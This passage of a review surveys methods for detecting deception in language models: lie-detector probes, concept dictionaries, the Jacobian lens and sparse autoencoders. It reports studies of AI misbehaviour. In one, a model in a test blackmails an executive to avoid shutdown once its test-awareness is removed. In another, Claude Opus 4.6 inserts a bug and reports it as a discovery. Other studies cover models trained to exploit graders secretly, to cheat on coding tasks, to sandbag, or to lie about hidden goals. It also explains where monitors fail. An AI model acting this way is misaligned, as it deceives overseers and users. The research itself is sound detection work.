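Natarajan and colleagues tested which of the analyst's choices matters most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets.

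| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default honest/dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The largest improvement came on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure, where the default probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. Probes trained on the test datasets still did far better, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

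The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers ran every type-specific probe on each dataset and reported the best score. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the benefit. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first again in 45% of trials. This would happen by chance in about 6% of trials, so much of the advantage is real.

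In a fairer test, the researchers generated lies of each of the 16 types and tested the matching probe on them. It beat the default probe for 12 types and ranked among the top three for eight, compared with three expected by chance. Knowing the type therefore helps, but for the other eight types, at least three probes designed for different types did better. Many of the probes also scored the same replies similarly, which suggests that the 16 named types correspond to fewer than 16 distinct patterns in the activations.

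### Role-play and spurious correlates

A model can also say something false because it is playing a character who believes it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered the same questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant.

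Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested seemed to do well, but in this version of the test a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. To rule this out, the researchers put the true and false replies after the same character prompt, and several probes then scored below chance.

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built datasets that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. One dataset separates truth from compliance with instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one follows it, so a probe that responds to obedience instead of honesty will rate the wrong answer as more honest. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

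| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
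| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on the compliance test, and it got most of the ordinary role-play cases backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row themselves. Its training data include questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so a model that answers truthfully is disobeying. They designed the probe for the compliance test and expected it to pass. Its score of 0.976 on the character replies is better evidence than that result that removing the correlation helps.

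This repair is limited because an analyst can remove a correlation from the training data only after thinking of it. Their result on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, shows this limit. The "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two other tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt. Something else must have caused this failure, and nobody has yet identified it.

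### Why the probes learn the wrong direction

One cause is that a small training set leaves the direction badly underdetermined. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers in each activation. If an analyst trains on 550 averaged activations, *a*₁ to *a*₅₅₀, at least 7,642 independent directions *u* satisfy

*u*·*a*₁ = *u*·*a*₂ = … = *u*·*a*₅₅₀ = 0.

If a direction *u* is orthogonal to every training activation *a*ᵢ, adding it to the probe's direction *w* leaves every training score unchanged, because (*w* + *u*)·*a*ᵢ = *w*·*a*ᵢ. But it may completely change the scores on new lies. The usual penalty on large weights gives such directions no weight, so the probe cannot detect any kind of deception that appears only along them.

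Even within the remaining 550 dimensions, the probe may have many ways to separate the examples. Suppose a model records truth as *t* and obedience as *c*, each +1 or −1, and stores them as the activation (*t*, 2*c*). If truthful replies always obey and false ones always disobey in training, the difference of means is (2, 4), and the probe's score is 2*t* + 8*c*. On test data where this pattern is reversed, true replies score 2 − 8 = −6 and false ones score +6, so the AUC is zero. The model still represents truth as clearly as before, but the probe gives more weight to obedience.

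Instruction pairs are especially prone to this because the two prompts differ in more than honesty. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of facts, which they interpret as evidence that their probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But changing the intention described in a prompt also changes its wording, the role it assigns and what counts as obeying it. Their finding shows that the subject of the training facts matters little, but it doesn't separate the effect of intention from that of wording.

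In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.000 in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer from a short direct question, so, as Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have detected the template rather than a general signal of deception.

Deception may also not be a single thing that a probe can detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, both true and false. The probes transferred well between these five types, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They did no better when the user had asked for false statements and the model violated the request by telling the truth.

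Despite these failures, the different kinds of lie may have something in common, since one probe trained on all of them together did well on each. Ying and colleagues then removed the shared directions step by step and found others that separated truth from falsehood in one domain but were near chance in the rest. Both general and specific directions exist, and a probe trained on one kind of lie may learn a mixture of them.

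They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. For probe directions *w*_A and *w*_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, they calculated

*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / (√(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A) √(*w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. But the formula needs *w*_B, a probe already trained on the target kind of lie, so an analyst can't use it for a kind that nobody has labelled.

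Examples labelled as deception may not be deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the belief it will create in someone else, from a conditioned response. A dog that whines by the door when it only wants to play may understand that it is misleading its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt that asks for role-play may produce acting rather than deception, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. If so, even a probe with a high AUC may be detecting something other than strategic deception.

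### Choosing which directions a probe may use

If a probe fails because it relies on the wrong directions, an analyst could restrict the directions it can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in a six-step experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, described in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play deception and tested them on sandbagging and two versions of insider trading, in which the model either gives a false account of a trade or confirms that account.

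1. They averaged the activations over each reply, standardised them and ran principal component analysis on the role-play data, keeping the top 100 components.
2. They trained an ordinary probe on the full role-play activations. Its AUC was 0.874 for confirmations, 0.706 for reports and 0.606 for sandbagging.
3. They trained probes on the test datasets, using only the 100 components. These scored between 0.869 and 0.950 on held-out examples, so the components contained enough information.
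4. They searched for a better subset. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUC on the test dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights to role-play data alone. With 8 to 15 components, the probe reached about 0.929 on reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.
5. They looked for a simple rule that would pick out this subset. Taking the components with the most variance worked only for confirmations, the easy case. Taking those to which the role-play probe gave most weight did no better than using everything. Taking those that best separated lies in the test dataset helped on reports, but fell below chance on sandbagging.
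6. They gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples for each component. It described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how well the direction should generalise. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

The 19 components raised the AUC on reports from 0.706 to 0.881, which closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search in step 4. On sandbagging, they raised it from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. The judge had seen no examples from the test datasets, so this is a real improvement in transfer, but the study was small, with one model and one source of training lies.

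The search in step 4 needs labelled examples of the new deception, so an analyst facing an unknown kind can use only the judge. The judge keeps directions whose descriptions sound like deception, so the prior is expressed in words instead of labels. People can read and dispute these descriptions, which is an advantage. But the judge can choose only among directions that vary strongly in role-play data, so it cannot select a feature that is inactive there.

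### Reading knowledge and persona separately

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) restricted the directions that probes could use in another way. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character, ran principal component analysis on the averages and trained probes on the first three components. This usually improved transfer to other datasets, though it sometimes hurt performance on the training dataset.

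When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for Llama 3.3 70B, its main direction at layer 20 usually scored deceptive denials of hazardous knowledge as less deceptive than honest responses, with an AUC of 0.148. The method's eight deceptive characters all controlled what they disclosed, but none pretended not to know something. After the researchers added four characters who feigned ignorance and six honest counterparts, the average AUC over five Liars' Bench datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.899 at the middle layer.

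However, the improvement may have little to do with which characters were added, because about one in six random additions to a random set of characters raised the average as much. To control for wording, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, the persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, while random directions scored as high as 0.733, so the persona directions had mostly been detecting the wording of denials.

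So the researchers built a separate direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and followed each with the same scripted denial. Since the replies are identical, the difference between the two sets' average activations should reflect whether the model knows the answer. The direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences.

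| Model | Knowledge direction, identical wording | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction requires no examples of lies, only a definition of one kind of lie, which is denying knowledge that one has. That definition is a more promising declaration than a collection of role-plays, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Gemma test had only 34 lies. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well, at 0.779. The lies and honest denials were also answers to different questions, so the direction may respond to differences between the questions.

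Summing the knowledge and persona scores gave an average AUC of 0.906 on Llama, no clear improvement on 0.899. None of the six detectors the researchers compared caught half the lies on any model when limited to flagging 1% of the honest replies in each dataset.

### Finer types or fewer declarations

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear, build a probe for each and test it on examples of that kind. This makes sense for a known threat. For example, a company worried about sandbagging should not rely on a probe trained to recognise a dishonest person talking about an unrelated subject, such as whales.

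But matching a probe to a type of deception requires knowing the type. An analyst who doesn't know it could run all 16 probes, but false alarms would add up. If each probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest replies would be flagged by at least one probe (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Keeping the total at 1% would require a much stricter threshold for each probe, which would then miss more lies. Because many of the probes agree, the combined false-alarm rate would actually be lower than 15%, but running all 16 would also catch fewer additional lies.

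More varied training data have not reliably solved the problem either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Natarajan and colleagues' wider range of prompts and tested it on 31 models that they had prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. Ying and colleagues' joint probe succeeded, but they tested it on the kinds of lie it had been trained on, and they warn that it may miss new kinds.

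Analysts can try to avoid specifying types of deception in advance, but most alternatives still require them to specify something. Moustafa and colleagues replaced the activations of Gemma 2 27B with features from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels. Detection hardly changed, perhaps because they still used labelled lies to decide which features mattered. Al Zami and colleagues found that a direction contrasting flatterers with critics transferred slightly better than their deception direction (0.936 against 0.917) when they excluded denials of hazardous knowledge. A signal of general misbehaviour may therefore be as useful as one the analyst has labelled "deception".

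Cooney and colleagues distinguish two possible uses for lie detectors. A detector could add some evidence to a wider investigation, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. More ambitiously, it could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence. The results support only the first use. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies. Its AUC on the trained models was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information that was lost at the chosen threshold.

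A separate language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. It needed no training on lies, but the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This advantage would disappear if a model left its reasons out of its written reasoning.

An analyst can reasonably use narrowly defined probes to look for the threats on a list, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, especially about kinds of deception not on the list. Al Zami and colleagues needed the labelled examples of feigned ignorance in Liars' Bench before they could add characters who tell that kind of lie.

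## Dictionaries whose concepts are fixed in advance

Unlike a probe, which measures only one concept, a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation, so the analyst can at least measure how much its entries fail to explain. Some dictionaries have entries that are named from the start, which their designers either train on labels or take from an existing list. How much such a dictionary hides depends on how many entries it has and what happens to activity that no entry covers.

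### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The strictest version is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classifying images. Here the designer builds the list into the network itself. One part of the network, *g*, gives the input a score for each declared concept, and a second part, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*),  answer = *f*(*c*).

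Training minimises errors in both the answers and the concept scores. A user can then read the scores, correct one that looks wrong and see how the answer changes.

Suppose the company rebuilds its email model this way, with one score for complaints and one for refund requests. The model has to predict which messages a manager should see, and managers want to see everything from journalists. The list has no concept for journalists, but the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so training might produce complaint scores like these:

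| | From a journalist | From anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Not a complaint | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the complaint concept looks perfectly accurate, but a flexible enough *f* can still use the exact score to infer whether the sender is a journalist. This is called leakage. Lowering a complaint's score from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the usual penalty, −ln *p*, only from 0.01 to 0.11, so training will favor the lower score whenever information about the sender reduces the penalty on the answers by more than that increase.

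Leakage merges an undeclared feature into a declared one. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it would close this channel, since two rounded scores can distinguish only four kinds of email. The model would then lose the journalist feature, unless it began encoding it by giving some emails the wrong scores. Rounding also tests for leakage without requiring the analyst to guess what leaked, because a large fall in accuracy suggests that the scores carried something undeclared. A small fall is harder to interpret, since rounding also removes uncertainty about the declared concepts.

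### Named and free latents

Designers can also leave room for information outside the declared concepts. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) attached a sparse autoencoder to one layer of GPT-2. They reserved a few of its entries, or latents, for declared concepts and left the rest free. The concepts were relations, such as a person's birth city or employer. One experiment had six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones, and another had 20 reserved and 100,000 free.

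Training had two stages. The first minimised *L*_SAE, the usual loss of a sparse autoencoder, and the second added three terms:

*L* = *L*_SAE + λ₁*L*_align + λ₂*L*_separate + λ₃*L*_value.

- *L*_align is low when the slot for the labelled relation is more active than the other slots.
- *L*_separate is the sum of the squared correlations between slots and free latents.
- *L*_value is low when a small extra network can predict the answer itself, such as the name of the city, from the slots alone.

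Yang and colleagues tested the six slots on questions about 1,000 invented people. At the best layer, the correct slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91.2% of questions whose wording they had kept out of training. An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents. They also tested whether adding a slot's direction to the activation would change the answer. When they boosted the university slot during a question about a birth date, the model answered "Wesleyan University". At the best strength, 84.7% of such changes produced the exact answer for the new relation.

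With labels but no separation term, the correct slot was still usually the most active (68.9% on new wordings), but only 4.6% of the changes worked. Yang and colleagues conclude that information about the relations had leaked into the free latents.

The separation term also makes it harder for the free latents to hold unexpected features that correlate with a declared concept. Suppose one email in 20 comes from a journalist, and 90% of journalists' emails are complaints, compared with 20% of all emails. Being from a journalist then has a correlation of 0.40 with being a complaint, so a free latent that detects journalists adds about 0.16 to the penalty. Training can reduce this by weakening the latent or by moving part of it into the complaint slot, which would merge the two features. The unexpected feature in the toy case, x₄, adds nothing to the penalty because it is independent of the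 declared concept. Sufficient dimension reduction has the opposite bias, since it keeps an undeclared feature only if it is related to the target. The effect of the separation term follows from the formula, but its size in practice would have to be measured by experiment.

The slots may also behave unpredictably on other text. Every training question was about exactly one of the declared relations, so the training included no cases where every slot should stay inactive. Yang and colleagues caution that the neat match between slots and relations is a product of their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

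Even so, fixed concepts can reveal something new about a model. In the experiment with 20 relations, GPT-2 had to combine two of them to answer questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The correct slots became reliably active well before the model could answer new questions correctly. The researchers had specified the relations, but not that the model would learn to represent them before it learned to use them.

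Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, handle the remainder differently. Their dictionary describes a model's inputs, such as images or heart recordings, instead of its activations. They write each input as

*x* = α₁*d*₁ + … + α_K*d*_K + *d*₀,

where the *d*'s are predefined patterns and *d*₀ is everything the patterns fail to rebuild. Since the sum equals the original input exactly, the model's prediction does not change. One of their measures of a pattern's importance is how much the prediction changes without it. Applied to the remainder, this would be *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *d*₀), and a large value would warn the analyst that the named patterns don't account for the decision.

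They also measured how much a predefined dictionary leaves unexplained. On images of handwritten digits, a dictionary of about 10,000 edge patterns defined by a formula had an average squared error of 0.032, almost twice the 0.017 of a dictionary of 800 patterns learned from the data.

### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

Nobody has a full list of the features a language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an unsupervised dictionary has found them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes judging unsupervised dictionaries against a supervised one. The paper studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary".

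They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first. The dictionary entry for Mary as recipient is the average activation over sentences in which Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. They then rebuilt each activation as

*a* ≈ average + *u*(recipient) + *u*(giver) + *u*(order).

The first test replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct name. The second keeps only what the reconstruction leaves out, which should weaken that preference. Further tests edit one attribute at a time and check whether the interpretation of each entry fits its effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues ran the same tests on sparse autoencoders. With some newer types, trained on sentences from the task, they could edit the attributes about as well as with the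 supervised dictionary.

The method scores a dictionary by what an analyst can do with it, so an autoencoder can score well even if its directions differ from the supervised ones. But the method gives no credit for finding a feature unrelated to the task. Suppose an autoencoder also has an entry for sentences set in shops, and the setting never affects which name the model gives. Judging by the design of the tests, that entry would earn no credit, and an autoencoder with limited room might score better without it. If the setting did affect the name, the first test could show that the supervised dictionary had lost something, just as a poor prediction of *y* reveals the loss of x₃ in the toy case.

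Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes "a crucial modeling decision". They took their three attributes from an earlier study in which researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small performs this task. An analyst has no such study to draw on when looking for a behaviour that nobody has noticed.

### The Jacobian lens

These supervised dictionaries cover between three attributes and 20 relations. A language model's vocabulary of tokens is a far longer ready-made list. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this vocabulary to build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which assigns a direction to every token. Roughly, a token's direction makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on other Claude models.

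The method has four steps.

1. Take the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t*. Calculate how much a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at the same token or a later one, *t*′. This table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the slopes over tokens and over 1,000 passages of text:

 *J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

3. Multiply a new activation by *J*_ℓ and rescale it. Then apply the model's unembedding matrix, *W*_U, which normally converts the final activation into a score for each token:

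 lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ*h*)).

4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

Each row of *W*_U*J*_ℓ is the direction for one token. Slopes from a single passage would mix a concept's general meaning with its use in that passage, so the method averages slopes across passages to try to isolate the general meaning. It needs no labels, and it beat two older lenses even with only ten passages.

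The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the activations, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

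The older tuned lens, trained to match the model's output, often showed the final answer at layers where the J-lens showed an intermediate step. Of the three lenses tested, the J-lens was the worst at predicting the next token and the best at recovering intermediate steps. Training a lens to match the full output may therefore be a good way to keep information but a poor way to make it readable, because a lens that predicts the output well can obscure the intermediate steps.

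### The J-space and the rest of the activation

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a combination of token directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of directions and allow only positive amounts:

*h* = *c*₁*v*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ + *r*, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25.

The J-space is their name for the set of points that such sums can reach without the remainder *r*. They chose 25 because about that many directions were usually active above chance. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, so most of the variance was in *r*.

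The J-space part of the model's representations held only 6–7% of the variance but had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They estimated the model's full representation of each item from its average activation when asked to talk about that item, then split this estimate into a J-space part and a remainder. With all changes scaled to the same size, exchanging the J-space parts of two items moved the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the remainders.

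The remainder still matters for other tasks. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. To break the lines correctly, it had to track the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed its answer. So while continuing the text, the model had used a quantity that the J-lens didn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also run without appearing in the J-space.

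To learn what lies outside the J-space, the researchers examined the entries of sparse autoencoders, excluding those that mainly triggered the next token. Even at the best layer, only about 15% of the remaining entries were closely aligned with a few token directions. The others mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. This is somewhat reassuring, but an important concept with no one-token name could also fall outside the J-space, and someone reading only the top tokens would miss it.

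### Surprises from a fixed vocabulary

One safety test measures whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will resort to blackmail. The model plays an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading the emails, the J-lens readout included "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Nobody had trained a probe to detect whether the model suspected a test. The words were in the vocabulary because people use them in ordinary text.

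Gurnee and colleagues then selected 28 tokens related to fakes, experiments and simulations, and removed their directions from the activations. The model had called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs, and this fell to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180. In most runs the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong, so suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

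The lens also produced revealing words in less artificial settings. After failing to find a bug in a program, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 received false search results about its developer, Anthropic, and ignored them in its answer. The readout at those results contained many words such as "fraud" and "injection". The second probably refers to prompt injection, which means planting text to manipulate a model.

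Another experiment used a model that researchers had trained to exploit its graders. The model had learned that the automated graders used in training favour certain things, such as recipes with chocolate, and that it should satisfy these biases without telling the user. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 tokens at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when researchers applied the older logit lens to the trained model.

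This is weaker evidence of discovery than the blackmail case, because Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective when they counted those two words. The same readouts also contained ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor who did not know the objective might have overlooked "bias". A similar caution applies to their tests of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, where they counted words from a fixed list that included "trick" and "secretly".

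A list of 25 words for every token and layer also gives an analyst many chances to find something suggestive. The comparison model guards against this in one case, and the removal experiment in the other. Together with the blackmail readouts, these checks are good evidence that a broad enough fixed vocabulary can reveal features nobody specified. The analyst's expectations still matter, but later, when someone decides which words to follow up.

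### Concepts the lens cannot name

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit into one token. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appeared as "black", which a reader had to recognise as the beginning of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension with directions for about 12,700 common words of any length. It identified longer words much better, but somebody had to choose the words beforehand. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes showed the final answer too early.

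A list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. The token "fake" appeared when a model recognised an artificial situation, when it read false search results and when it was inventing a bug. In the first two cases the model was noticing a falsehood, and in the third it was producing one. An auditor looking for deception needs to tell these apart, but the token is the same for both.

In about the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what they contain. They also couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some later positions.

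They also compared the J-lens with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. An AI investigator used one tool or the other to judge 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. It did about as well with either tool on four transcripts. In one of the others, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. The sentence descriptions indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka", while the J-lens showed no Russia-related tokens there. But the researchers had based the correct answers on the sentence descriptions, so the J-lens may have missed this representation, or the answers may be wrong.

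### When averaging cancels a feature

The lens relies on average slopes, and averages can hide things. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate these slopes to ordinary regression. If the activations follow a normal distribution and *f* is the function that turns them into later outputs, then

average Jacobian of *f* = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹,

which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Real activations aren't normal and *f* is curved, so the match is only approximate. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors were larger in earlier layers, which may help to explain the noisy readouts there.

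The toy case shows what a straight line can miss. Suppose the score the model gives to some token is

*s* = x₂ + x₃² − 1.

The slopes of *s* along the four coordinates are 0, 1, 2x₃ and 0. The slope along x₃ is 2.4 when x₃ is 1.2 and −2.4 when x₃ is −1.2. Because x₃ averages zero, this slope does too, and the averaged slopes are (0, 1, 0, 0). A lens built from them would read x₂ and miss x₃, even though x₃ strongly affects the score.

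Sliced inverse regression misses x₃ for much the same reason. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, not a finding about language models. The cancellation doesn't require a normal distribution, since 2x₃ averages zero whenever x₃ does. In a real network, the lens may miss less, because if a later layer computes x₃² and stores it along its own direction, the lens may be able to read it there.

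Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, describe more generally which directions survive the averaging. They show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction *v* is a product of three factors:

‖*Jv*‖ = *a* × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small change along *v* has on the output. The factor ρ_τ is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token and lower if it varies, and ρ_c measures the same consistency across contexts. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the other half, ρ_c is zero and the lens does not show the direction, however large *a* is.

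Ostrow and colleagues confirmed this with an ideal predictor for an artificial sequence in which a key sometimes reversed a signal's meaning. When the key reversed it half the time, the signal averaged to zero. This cancellation was much weaker in a small transformer trained on the same sequence, possibly because the transformer had learned a representation that did not depend on the key. In four open language models, J-lens directions were more consistent across tokens and contexts than random directions.

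The lens's formula does not include variance, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction chosen by the lens can account for almost any share of the variance. This fits the finding that the J-space matters despite its small share. The lens therefore avoids the implicit prior of principal component analysis that high-variance directions matter most, but it introduces another, that important directions have consistent effects. A feature for journalists might not count as important under this prior if it made the email model's replies to complaints more formal and its other replies less formal.

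Averaging can hide most of a rare feature's effect even when the slope never changes sign. Suppose x₄ adds max(0, x₄ − 2.5) to a token's score. On one input in 200, x₄ is +5, so it adds 2.5 and the score's slope with respect to x₄ is 1. On all other inputs, it adds nothing and the slope is 0. The average slope is therefore 0.005, and when x₄ is +5 the lens estimates its effect as 0.005 × 5 = 0.025, a hundredth of the real effect. If later layers responded linearly to x₄, the slope would be the same on every input and averaging would lose nothing. The lens's accuracy on a rare feature therefore depends on whether the network responds to small changes in that feature even when it is inactive.

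Both studies suggest changes to the averaging. Yan and colleagues recovered intermediate concepts better when they averaged only the 10–20% of positions with the largest slopes. This might help with rare triggers, but positive and negative slopes could still cancel. Ostrow and colleagues propose lenses that weight later tokens by a wave instead of equally. This makes it easier to detect features that change quickly from token to token.

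*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) shows that the readout also depends on how the network would behave on activations it doesn't normally produce. An analyst who suspects that averaging has hidden something can examine the slopes for a single input, where nothing cancels across contexts. At x₃ = 1.2, for example, the analyst would see the slope of 2.4. But those slopes describe what the direction does in that one context, and the analyst would have to work out again what the direction means in general.

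## The assumptions inside sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions that reconstruct a model's activations, and analysts name those directions afterwards, whereas a dictionary of declared concepts starts with the names. Supporters of SAEs hope that naming the directions last will reveal features nobody thought to look for. But the training objective still favours some kinds of feature over others, and most people who use an SAE did not choose it for that reason.

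### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of amounts *z*, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries in those amounts:

*z* = *g*(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ),  *â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*_M*d*_M + *b*_d.

The *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary, the *b*'s are constants, and *g* is a rule that sets most amounts to zero. In the classic version, training adjusts all the weights to minimise

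‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*_M).

An SAE with more entries than dimensions could rebuild every activation perfectly from meaningless directions, so the second term penalises using many entries at once. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) justify this penalty by noting that a data set may involve a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence involves very few.

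The common types of SAE differ in the rule *g*. Suppose four entries receive the scores (3, 1, −2, 0.5).

| Type | Rule | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | set negative scores to zero | (3, 1, 0, 0.5) |
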